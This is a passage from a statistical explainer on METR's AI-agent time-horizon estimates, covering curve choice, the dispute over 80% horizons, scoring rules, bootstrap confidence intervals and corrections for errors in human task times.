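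As a result, a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For illustration, suppose that increasing difficulty lowers the logit of success by 0.2 over the first interval and by 1.9 over the second. The table shows three agents' success rates under Model 1.

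| Agent's 50% horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 45% | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 50% | 13% |
| 5 hours | 89% | 87% | 50% |

The first two agents are almost equally good, even though one has ten times the time horizon of the other. The third agent is far better than both. On METR's plot, the increase from the first agent to the second would look the same size as the increase from the second to the third. A straight line with METR's shared slope of about 0.84 would also make them equal, at 1.9 in the logit each.

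Time horizons in the flat region are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small error in estimating an agent's ability changes its horizon a lot. Allowing for the flat region substantially changed the 50% horizons of the agents there, moving some outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

The flat region is compatible with the straight line that Liu and colleagues found. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and the interval from 2 to 30 minutes covers less than a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong there. Moss also saw little curvature and thought a straight line fit decently, although he noticed that some of the shortest tasks were much easier than the line predicted.

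Nguyen and Fithian suggest two explanations for a region where difficulties vary widely but the curve is flat. Difficulty may be hard to predict there, or human time may be the wrong predictor. The flat region could also be specific to METR's choice of tasks. This region matters little for current leading agents, whose horizons are many hours, but difficulty may not keep rising steadily when METR adds longer tasks. Another flat region at, say, 50 to 200 hours would make time horizons rise sharply with little improvement in the agents.

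One way around the problem is to report abilities without converting them into time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from Model 2, and the results matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than Model 2's own time horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability even where they misstate the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The research group Epoch AI already publishes a measure of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) revised the index to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. However, an ability score has no everyday meaning, unlike a time horizon such as "four hours of a programmer's work".

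### Typical tasks and average success

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, which Moss calls typical success. It can also mean that the agent's success rate averaged over all one-hour tasks is 80%, which Moss calls marginal success. Marginal success is the relevant measure for someone who is about to give the agent a one-hour task and knows only its length.

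Suppose that tasks of every length are equally likely to be easy, average or hard. An agent has a 50% horizon of two hours on tasks of average difficulty, with a logistic slope of 1. Its logit of success is 2 higher on easy tasks and 2 lower on hard ones.

| Human time | Easy | Average | Hard | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 89% | 52% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 80% | 35% | 71% |
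| 2 hours | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 20% | 3% | 29% |

At two hours, the agent's success rate is as far above 50% on the easy task as it is below 50% on the hard one, so the two definitions give the same 50% horizon. At 30 minutes, the agent succeeds on 80% of runs at the average task. Its success rate is only 17 points higher on the easy task, because success rates level off near 100%, but 45 points lower on the hard one. The typical 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, while the mean success rate doesn't reach 80% until tasks are as short as 15 minutes. For long tasks, the mean success rate is instead higher than the success rate on the average task.

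### The dispute over 80% horizons

In February 2026, Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. He argued that METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, so its 80% horizons describe typical tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for typical tasks but 0.8 minutes for the average over tasks.

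Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied under Moss's post. He agreed that the average is the right quantity but said that METR's method already comes close to it. When METR fits its logistic curve, it includes the runs on all tasks of around an hour, even the unusually hard and easy ones. METR couldn't calculate typical success, because it never estimates which tasks are of average difficulty for their length.

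Barry, a statistician who works with METR, added that the differences between tasks are reflected in the slope of METR's curve. In the three-task example, the slope is 1 within each kind of task, but a logistic curve with a slope of 2/3 matches the means in the last column to within about one percentage point. That curve's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, the correct value for the average. An analyst who fits one curve to all the tasks therefore gets roughly the average without any extra step. The extra step is necessary in models like Moss's, which give each task its own difficulty and so have steeper curves.

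Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say that METR's method measures typical success. He still doubted that it measures the average, since it never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks. METR's curve only approximates the average, because an average of logistic curves isn't exactly logistic. In the three-task example, the curve is about two points too low for one-minute tasks, which is very different from a tenfold overstatement.

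Barry also built his own Bayesian model, which takes the average explicitly, as Moss's does. For recent leading agents, its 80% horizons were about twice METR's. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, partly because of how he selected the data, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. So the estimates from two models meant to estimate the same quantity differ by more than a factor of ten, with METR's figures in between.

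### How estimated human times enter the dispute

After a quick look at Moss's code, Barry guessed that the two models treat estimated human times differently. Suppose an expert estimates one hour for a task that would take people four. Agents will fail it more often than other one-hour tasks, so in a model that treats the estimate as exact, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Moss used a single spread for all tasks, so errors in the estimates made the differences in difficulty look larger. A larger spread lowers average success on short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon.

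Barry handled the two kinds of task separately. He defined the 80% horizon in terms of tasks with measured human times and used only those tasks to calculate the spread around the curve. Moss, who had used METR's times mostly unchanged, agreed that this difference could explain why his own horizons were shorter.

The errors in task lengths are large. In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. On a natural logarithmic scale, the errors in experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05, compared with about 1.55 for Moss's whole spread. But only 29% of the tasks rely on these estimates. If the estimates' errors simply add to the real differences in difficulty, removing them would reduce one standard deviation of Moss's spread from a factor of 4.7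 to about 4.2.

That is too little to explain the disagreement. Even the full spread is too small to produce, by itself, the factor of 26 between Moss's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the typical and average 80% horizons is widest for an agent that solves every task below some level of difficulty and none above it. For such an agent, the average 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one by a factor of 4.7 raised to the power 0.84, or about 3.7, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. The factor is smaller for agents whose success falls more gradually. It is only two in the three-task example, even though the spread there is slightly larger than Moss's estimate.

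Something else in the model must account for the rest. One candidate is discrimination, which Moss allowed to vary between tasks. If a task has very low discrimination, an agent's success rate on it stays near 50% even when the task is far easier than the agent's limit, so a few such tasks could lower the average for short tasks. Kwa couldn't explain Moss's low average either.

Errors in human times also flatten METR's own curve, which lowers its 80% horizons. To estimate this effect, METR added more error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The correction raised 80% horizons by about 20%, although anything from no change to 50% was plausible. This supports Barry's view that METR's 80% horizons are too short, but it explains only part of his factor of two. Korenblit, a data science student who extended Moss's model to treat human times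 as uncertain, also found that assuming larger errors in experts' estimates made little difference.

The best evidence against a tenfold overstatement of METR's 80% horizons comes from Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2. It gives every task its own difficulty and averages over tasks, as Moss recommends, but for the strongest agents its success curves nearly match those of the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian also compared the curves with the raw share of successful runs in each range of task lengths. This share averages over easy and hard tasks, and on short tasks it would be well below the logistic curve if the horizons were ten times too long.

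Barry's horizons apply to tasks that somebody has timed. A manager deciding whether to give an agent a task usually has only a guess at how long it would take a person, and that guess may be off by a factor of four. The prediction should account for this error. For an agent with a long horizon, doing so lowers the predicted chance of success on a task thought to be short, because the task may turn out to be much longer.

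## Testing how well a model fits

The previous sections describe several curves for predicting success from task length, and several assumptions about how much success rates on individual tasks vary around the curve. Comparing their predictions with the recorded runs can rule some of them out. A score shows only which of two models predicts better, so it makes sense to start with plots, which can show what is wrong with a model.

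### Fitted curves and observed success rates

To check a success curve, the analyst sorts an agent's runs into bins by task length and plots each bin's success rate on the same graph as the curve. Nguyen and Fithian use bins that each span a factor of four in human time, centred on 1, 4, 16 minutes and so on. They plot each rate at the average human time of the runs in the bin, rather than at the bin's centre, because tasks often cluster towards one end.

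The observed shares will scatter around even a perfect curve. A misfit is more systematic, with several neighbouring bins on the same side of the curve or many agents deviating in the same way. For example, suppose an agent succeeds half the time on both 4-minute and 16-minute tasks. A logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 8 minutes and METR's shared slope of 0.84 predicts 64% and 36%, so the observed rate is 14 percentage points below the curve for the 4-minute tasks and 14 above it for the 16-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found this kind of misfit for six agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which is how the flat region in difficulty appears on such a plot.

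The curve also fits poorly where agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, as in METR's plot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's first data release, success drops suddenly at a task length of about one minute, where the single-step tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. A smooth curve can't follow this drop, and the change in the kind of task may explain it better than the change in length.

Error bars help show whether a deviation could be due to chance, but the usual ones are too short. Nguyen and Fithian's 95% bars treat all the runs in a bin as independent. For a bin with 20 tasks, eight runs of each and a success rate of 50%, the bars extend 8 percentage points either way. If tasks of this length have a dispersion of 0.5, they should extend 16. These plots also use the same runs that were used to fit the curve. They can reveal a bad curve, but a close match doesn't show that a curve is good,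 because a flexible curve will pass close to the observed rates whether or not it predicts new tasks well.

The analyst can group runs by predicted success rate instead of by task length. A model is calibrated if 70% of the runs with a predicted rate of 70% succeed, and likewise for every other prediction. The result can depend on how the runs are grouped. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by fitting the outcomes with a step function that never falls as the predicted rate rises. A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing tasks, for example if it predicts the overall average for every run. A plot that pools all agents can also look calibrated even when predictions are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones.

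### The spread of success counts

A model can predict the average success rate correctly at every task length and still be wrong about how much success rates vary among tasks of the same length. The table shows what a beta-binomial model predicts for 100 tasks, each run eight times, with an average success rate of 0.5.

| Successes in eight runs | Tasks if rho = 0 | Tasks if rho = 0.1 | Tasks if rho = 0.5 |
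|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 | 5 | 39 |
| 1, 2, 6 or 7 | 28 | 40 | 38 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 71 | 55 | 23 |

All three columns have the same average, so a plot of average success can't distinguish them.

A test of fit should compare predicted counts with observed counts, not the fitted distribution of success rates with the observed rates. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, observed rates vary partly because each task gets only a few runs. With rho = 0, every task in the table has a true success rate of 50%, yet 29 of the 100 have an observed rate of at most 25% or at least 75%.

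In real data, the predicted success rate varies by task and agent, so simulation is the easiest method. The computer draws a success rate for each agent at each task from the fitted model, simulates the runs, and counts the agent-task pairs whose runs all succeed or all fail. After a thousand repetitions, the analyst can see whether the observed count is within the simulated range.

Any model without dispersion fails this check on METR's data, where 83% of sets are unanimous instead of the expected 60% or so. A beta-binomial version of METR's curve with rho fixed at 0.1, one of the alternatives METR tried, probably fails it too. For sets of eight runs, a rho of 0.1 raises the predicted share of unanimous sets by at most about 11 percentage points, whatever the predicted success rate. That would bring 60% to about 71% at most, well short of 83%.

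A more demanding test is to fit the spread to a few runs and check its predictions against many more. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) did this for 104 combinations of an AI system and a benchmark, each with 80 recorded runs per task. The researchers fitted a mixture of up to four beta distributions to five runs per task, used it to predict pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60, and compared both predictions with estimates from all 80 runs. The average error was 1.4 percentage points on a set of 3,600 science questions and 4.8 points on sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. Putting each task's observed success rate directly into the formulas gave errors of 13.7 and 12.9 points. A single beta distribution was enough for every fit to the science questions, according to a criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

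Their test of the confidence intervals was easier to pass. On 30 problems from a 2025 competition, the 95% intervals contained the 80-run value for all 20 AI systems and all three quantities they checked. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they allow for the choice of problems. The 80-run values come from the same 30 problems, so the intervals should contain them much more than 95% of the time.

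### Scoring a prediction

Two reasonable curves often look equally good on a plot, so the analyst needs a number for how well each one predicts. A scoring rule gives every prediction a penalty that depends on the outcome, and the model with the lower average penalty is better. The rule is proper if the forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. The two most common proper rules, for a predicted success rate p, are

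- the log score, which is −ln p after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure
- the Brier score, which is (1 − p)² after a success and p² after a failure.

A forecast of 0.8 therefore gets a log score of 0.22 if the run succeeds and 1.61 if it fails. Its Brier scores for the same two outcomes are 0.04 and 0.64. The table compares this forecast with others for a task on which the agent's true success rate is 0.8.

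| Forecast | Log score: success | Log score: failure | Log score: average | Brier score: success | Brier score: failure | Brier score: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.526 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.500 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.545 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.382 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Both averages are lowest when the forecast equals the true rate, 0.8. Even a perfect forecast doesn't get a score of zero, because the outcome of a single run is partly luck. For the Brier score, the average penalty is the true rate times one minus the true rate, plus the square of the forecast's error. Replacing forecasts that are off by about 3 percentage points with perfect ones improves the Brier score by only about 0.001, so small differences in the score can matter.

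The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near certainty. Raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the average Brier score by less than a fifth but more than doubles the average log score. A forecast of exactly 1 gets an infinite log score if the run fails. In a solar flare example from Dimitriadis and colleagues, one of four forecasts had an infinite average log score but a better Brier score than one of the others. The log score's sensitivity to confident errors also causes METR's problem with failures on easy tasks, because maximizing the likelihood of independent runs is the same as minimizing their log score.

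### Leaving out whole families

A model with many parameters can score well on the runs used to fit it by matching random variation in those runs. The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which the analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and scores its predictions for the part left out. The analyst repeats this until every part has been left out once.

The result of the test depends a lot on which data the analyst leaves out. If the analyst leaves out single runs, the model will already have been fitted to about seven other runs by the same agent at the same task. Since most sets of runs either all succeed or all fail, a model that only stored the result for each task would do very well, though it would be useless for a new task. Leaving out whole tasks is better, but an agent's success at building a 3 × 3 crossword still helps a lot in predicting whether it can build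 a 5 × 5 one. METR, like Nguyen and Fithian, therefore leaves out whole task families.

There are two ways to test a model on task families left out of the fit. METR takes one agent and one family at a time, removes that agent's runs on the family's tasks, refits the curve and predicts the missing results. Nguyen and Fithian divide the 79 families into five groups of about 16 and leave out one group at a time for all agents. The choice hardly matters for METR's curves, which don't estimate how difficult individual tasks are, but a model that does can use other agents' results, which the first method keeps, to estimate how hard the missing tasks are. The second method is therefore the right one for predicting results on a task that no agent has tried.

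Scoring also requires a choice of weights. Nguyen and Fithian score every model three ways: with all tasks weighted equally, with all task families weighted equally, and with METR's square-root compromise.

### A score for the time horizon itself

The log and Brier scores measure how well the whole curve fits. To test an 80% horizon alone, the analyst can treat it as a rule for delegating work, in which the agent gets every task shorter than the horizon and no others. Each failed run on a shorter task adds a penalty of 0.8, and each successful run on a longer task adds 0.2, because the rule would have missed that success. For the horizon at success rate q, the penalties are q and 1 − q. Statisticians call this an elementary score.

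For example, suppose one model puts an agent's 80% horizon at 20 minutes and another puts it at 40. Their predictions differ only for tasks between 20 and 40 minutes long. If the agent succeeds in 75 of 100 runs at those tasks, the penalty is 75 × 0.2 = 15 for the shorter horizon and 25 × 0.8 = 20 for the longer one. If it succeeds in 85, the penalties are 17 and 12, so the longer horizon fits better. The penalties are equal at exactly 80 successes, as they should be for an 80% horizon.

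The score is noisy because only the runs between the two horizons count toward it. To reduce the noise, Nguyen and Fithian average the score over success rates from 0.45 to 0.55 for the 50% horizon, and from 0.75 to 0.85 for the 80% horizon.

A Murphy diagram plots a model's average elementary score for every q between 0 and 1. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) introduced it because different proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently, with no obvious reason to prefer one. Every proper scoring rule for successes and failures is a weighted sum of elementary scores. The Brier score weights every q equally. The log score weights each q in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)), so q = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as q = 0.5.

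If one model's line on the diagram is lower than another's at every q, that model therefore has the better score under every proper rule and is the better choice for every user, whatever chance of success they require before handing over a task. If the lines cross, the choice depends on the chance the user requires. For someone who needs 80% reliability, the better model is the one whose line is lower near q = 0.8, even if the other has the better Brier score.

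### The published comparisons

METR compared about a dozen curves in March 2026, using squared error and the log score. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both. The Weibull curve, most of the logistic curves with separate slopes, and a method called LOESS were close behind. LOESS assumes no overall shape and fits a short line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data. Since LOESS did no better than the logistic curve, the logistic's rigid shape can't be reducing accuracy much, at least when fitting only one agent's results.

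However, models with similar scores can give different horizons. The version with the mistaken penalty on the slope scored about as well as the corrected one, but the correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. METR found the mistake by examining the method, and comparing scores would probably not have revealed it.

Nguyen and Fithian took the winner, the logistic with a shared slope, as their baseline. They compared it with their Model 1, which lets difficulty vary nonlinearly with task length, and Model 2, which also gives each task its own difficulty. They used four scores (log, Brier and the elementary scores near 0.5 and 0.8) with three weightings each, making 12 measures. Both models had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12. These results are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be, because all the measures use the same runs and fitted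 curves.

To see how much of the difference could be chance, they scored both models on the same runs, took the difference in scores, and calculated a confidence interval from how much that difference varied between families. For individual agents, most of these intervals include zero, so the evidence for the new models comes from pooling all 26 agents. On the Murphy diagram, the new models are better than the baseline almost everywhere above q = 0.4, but the advantage is less clear below that.

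Much of the gain comes from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of which are from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest agents, the curves from all three models nearly coincide, so the comparison gives no strong reason to change those curves.

None of the 12 measures tests the dispersion, because each depends only on the predicted success rate for a single run. A model with the right average but a badly wrong rho would score the same as a model with both right. The analyst can test both together with the log-likelihood of the complete sets of runs, which also depends on how strongly the runs agree. Nguyen and Fithian define this score too, but warn that a model can score well on it while estimating the success rates poorly.

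### Patterns in the errors

Even when a model does better than every alternative it is compared with, its errors can still contain information. An agent's error, or residual, on a task is its observed success rate minus the predicted one. Suppose a curve predicts that two agents will each succeed 60% of the time on one-hour tasks. Both succeed 90% of the time on one such task and 20% on another, so both have residuals of +0.3 and −0.4. If the model had captured everything the agents have in common, knowing one agent's residual on a task would not help us predict the other's.

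In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute looked for such patterns in METR's data. Ududec calculated the residuals from METR's logistic curves, then correlated them between every pair of agents. The correlations formed blocks, meaning that some groups of agents had residuals that tended to rise and fall together. The correlations between pairs of tasks formed even clearer blocks.

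Ududec then tried a model that divides a task into n steps, all of which the agent must do well enough. If π₁ is the chance of getting through the first step, π₂ the chance of getting through the second after succeeding at the first, and so on, the success rate is the product

p = π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ = exp(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)),

where sᵢ = −ln πᵢ is the surprisal of step i. For three steps with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the surprisals are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.051. They add up to 0.380, and exp(−0.380) = 0.684, the same as the product of the three chances.

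This much is true of any task that consists of necessary steps. The model's main assumption is that the total surprisal grows roughly as a power of the task's length. The logarithm of the surprisal is then the sum of an effect for the agent, an effect for the task, a multiple of the logarithm of the length, and noise. Raising the agent's or the task's effect acts like raising the risk of failure on each further step. Apart from the noise, this is the same kind of formula as the frailty model in the section on survival curves, with the task's effect as the frailty.

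With this model, the blocks in the correlations between agents disappeared. This shows that METR's curve leaves out something the agents have in common, but it is weak evidence that agents fail step by step, because the new model also gives each task its own effect, which METR's curve doesn't have. If a task is unusually hard for its length, every agent that might otherwise have solved it gets a negative residual, and that alone makes agents' residuals correlate. A logistic curve with task difficulties, like Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2, might remove the blocks just as well. Ududec's talk doesn't include that comparison or any held-out scores, and it doesn't define what counts as a step in an actual run.

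The blocks in the correlations between tasks remained. Ududec doesn't know why, but suggests that they may come from the mix of tasks or from something the model still gets wrong. One possible explanation is that agents have different strengths. An agent with a lot of training in cybersecurity would do better than predicted on most cybersecurity tasks, while a rival with the same overall ability would do worse. A single effect per task can't describe this, because it makes the task harder or easier for every agent. Model 2's rho can't either, because it lets an agent do better than predicted on one task without making it any more likely to do so on the next. If this explanation is right, the model would need to give each agent separate abilities for different kinds of work.

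### Equal scores and different predictions

All these tests cover only tasks like the ones in the collection and agents already in the data. Leaving out a task family shows how well a model predicts other software tasks of up to 30 hours. It can't show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, because the collection has no tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian's bending curve and a straight line could score identically today and give very different horizons once longer tasks exist.

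Testing a model on held-out tasks also doesn't detect errors caused by broken tasks. In a January note, METR (2026) pointed out that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were impossible because of mistakes, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. A model that predicted a 98% success rate on the easiest tasks would still predict results on held-out tasks very well, because those tasks would contain the same mistakes.

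The problem is worst for predictions about later agents. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss combined one model of task difficulty with four trends in agents' ability over time. All four had a Brier score of 0.067, and their log scores on left-out results, summed over the whole dataset, differed by at most about 6 points. But the straight-line trend reached a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, an accelerating trend reached it in November 2027, and a trend that levels off almost never did.

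The close scores are not very surprising, because Moss's model lets each agent's ability differ from the trend. Its predictions for an agent's left-out results therefore depend mainly on that agent's other results and hardly at all on the trend. A real test of the trends would leave out every run by the newest agents and predict those runs from the older agents' results.

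## Measuring how far the estimates depend on the data and the assumptions

METR's estimate of an agent's time horizon depends on the tasks, the curve fitted to the results, and the human completion times. Its published confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for the choice of curve or uncertainty in the human times. To measure how much those two matter, an analyst has to change them and repeat the fit.

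### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates collecting new data by drawing at random from the existing data, with replacement, so the same item can come up several times or not at all. METR draws at three levels, separately for each agent:

1. Draw 79 task families from the 79 in the collection.
2. From each family drawn, draw as many tasks as the family contains.
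3. From each task drawn, draw as many runs as the agent made at it.
4. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval. Each resample leaves out about 29 of the 79 families (37%), so a horizon that depends heavily on a few of them will vary a lot between resamples.

Resampling only the runs would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. In METR's data, most sets of runs either all succeed or all fail, and drawing eight runs from eight successes always gives eight successes. Suppose an agent attempts each of 40 two-hour tasks eight times, and the tasks come in ten families of four. It succeeds on every run in five of the families and fails on every run in the other five. The table shows the 95% interval for its success rate under different kinds of resampling, and the 50%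 horizons that these rates imply with a slope of 0.84.

| What the analyst resamples | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task | exactly 50% | exactly 2 hours |
| All 320 runs, ignoring tasks | 45% to 55% | 1.5 to 2.6 hours |
| Tasks, ignoring families | 35% to 65% | 57 minutes to 4.2 hours |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 20% to 80% | 23 minutes to 10.4 hours |

The last row is the right one for predicting results on new families, because the agent has shown only that it can do five kinds of task out of ten. Resampling at all three levels makes the interval slightly too wide. The observed differences between families already include some chance variation from the tasks and runs within them, and resampling those tasks and runs adds it again. For families with a single task, eight runs and a dispersion of 0.5, the interval is about 5% too wide.

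### Intervals for two agents

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In its January 2026 commentary, METR said it had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals for earlier agents had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. Cotra gives an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12.

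Both intervals extend much further above the estimate than below it. Some resamples leave out most of the long tasks that the agent failed, so they contain little data to keep the fitted curve from moving far to the right. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the collection, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve as much as on any results.

The intervals show how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, as METR (2026) explained when it released its second set. That set, which shares 155 tasks with the first, provided a partial check on the intervals. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The 57% fall is a change by a factor of 2.3 despite the shared tasks, so the wide intervals don't seem overly cautious.

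These intervals can still mislead when comparing two agents. Suppose a second agent solves the same five families as the agent in the table, plus a sixth. Its interval is 30% to 90%, which mostly overlaps the first agent's 20% to 80%. But if the analyst draws the same families for both agents each time, the second does at least as well in every resample. METR resamples each agent separately, so its published intervals don't show this. METR says that the error bars for comparisons are a bit smaller, but that it makes little sense to care whether a new agent is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

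A bootstrap cannot represent kinds of tasks that are missing from the collection. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on reading the screen.

### Changing one choice at a time

In March 2026, METR changed parts of its analysis one by one to see how much the horizons would change. Opus 4.6's horizon changed the most in most of these tests because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set.

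| Change | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 (12 hours in the standard fit) | Other recent agents |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of tasks (the bootstrap) | 5.3 to 66 hours | often a factor of two either way |
| Different curve | about 8 to 12 hours | generally smaller changes |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | mostly within 5–10% |
| Correction for errors in human times | about 7.6 hours | little change before Opus 4.5 |
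| Human times capped at eight hours | 10–15% lower | 10–15% lower |

The choice of curve matters more for the 80% horizon, which varies about twofold for Opus 4.6, than for the 50% horizon, which varies 1.5-fold. Most of the difference comes from how each curve handles occasional failures on easy tasks. Scores on held-out task families can't distinguish most of the curves. When METR left out the single-step tasks that take people a few seconds, the horizons changed by less than 10%.

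The third row shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five of the RE-Bench research problems that remain in the second set. Opus 4.5 solved one of these five every time. On the other four, its success rate averaged 25%, while Opus 4.6 averaged about 96%. Long tasks like these are scarce in the set, so excluding them removes much of the evidence that Opus 4.6 can do long tasks.

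A sudden improvement on public tasks could mean the developer had trained the AI model on them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. METR thinks the agent is probably very good at optimization, which most of these problems require. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests. If METR is right, the 12-hour estimate isn't inflated by cheating, but it still depends on how many optimization problems METR chose to include. *How to game the METR plot* raises a related worry about the first release. The topics of its tasks are public, so a developer could raise an agent's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Leaving out the public tasks wouldn't remove that advantage, because the topics of the private tasks are known too.

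### Errors in human times

All these fits treat a task's human time as exact. To measure the actual error, METR assumed that each successful human attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. It estimated the spread of this factor from tasks that several people had completed. The factor's natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.78, so 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length. The geometric mean of four attempts falls within a factor of 1.65 of it 80% of the time. METR got the corresponding factor of four for experts' estimates from tasks that an expert had estimated before anybody timed them.

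Errors of this size lower the estimated 80% horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that truly take two hours, with a slope of 0.84. Now suppose half of the tasks recorded as two hours really take eight hours, and the other half really take 30 minutes. The agent succeeds on 56% of the eight-hour tasks, 24 points below 80%, but on 93% of the 30-minute tasks, only 13 points above it. Its average on "two-hour" tasks falls to 74%, so its 80% horizon appears shorter than two hours.

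Errors in the recorded times of the longest tasks make the strongest agents look better. Long tasks are scarce, so a task with a very long recorded time is often a shorter one that somebody overestimated. For example, suppose a set has 24 tasks that truly take four hours, 12 that take eight and six that take 16. At each true length, a third of the recorded times are half the true value, a third are correct and a third are double. Six tasks then have a recorded time of 16 hours, but four of them really take eight.

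An agent with a true horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.84 should succeed on 36% of 16-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 45% of those recorded as 16 hours. It succeeds on 56% of those recorded as eight hours, because many of them really take four. Its success rate therefore appears to fall to 50% at about 12 hours instead of eight. This would affect an agent with a horizon of a few minutes much less, because the set has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that.

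One simple check is to cap every task's human time at eight hours. METR considers this conservative because it believes several tasks do take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent agents fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated times can't be the main reason for the long horizons. But the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

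### Adding error to estimate its effect

METR's other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more error to the human times and then extrapolates back to zero error. METR used this method to correct 80% horizons.

METR multiplied the recorded times by random factors whose variance, on the logarithmic scale, was λ times that of the existing errors. It made 200 altered datasets for each value of λ and refitted the curve to each. It then described the results with the formula

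horizon with added error / horizon from the recorded data = exp(gλ),

where g is a number estimated from the simulations. The recorded data correspond to λ = 0. Since the total error variance is proportional to 1 + λ, error-free data correspond to λ = −1, and the corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−g).

For Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies that g is about 0.45 for that horizon. It raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. By the same formula, doubling the error variance would raise the 50% horizon to about 19 hours.

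The correction also brings the different curves closer together, as the table of 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 shows. The uncorrected values are approximate.

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
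| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The shared-slope fit hardly changes, probably because errors in the human times raise a strong agent's horizon largely by flattening that agent's own curve. This is another reason to prefer a shared slope for 50% horizons. The last column also shows the risk of testing only one change at a time. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the horizon inside the published interval, but two changes together put it at the lower limit of 5.3 hours.

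SIMEX doesn't justify much confidence in these numbers, though. The simulations only add error, so the result depends on the trend continuing where there are no data. The trend is also noisy. In individual simulations that doubled the error variance, the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere between 0% and 60%. The method also needs the size and form of the errors as inputs. It failed for the 50% horizon from LOESS, the flexible method from the previous section, because some of the altered datasets gave curves that never crossed 50%.

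### Errors that all tasks share

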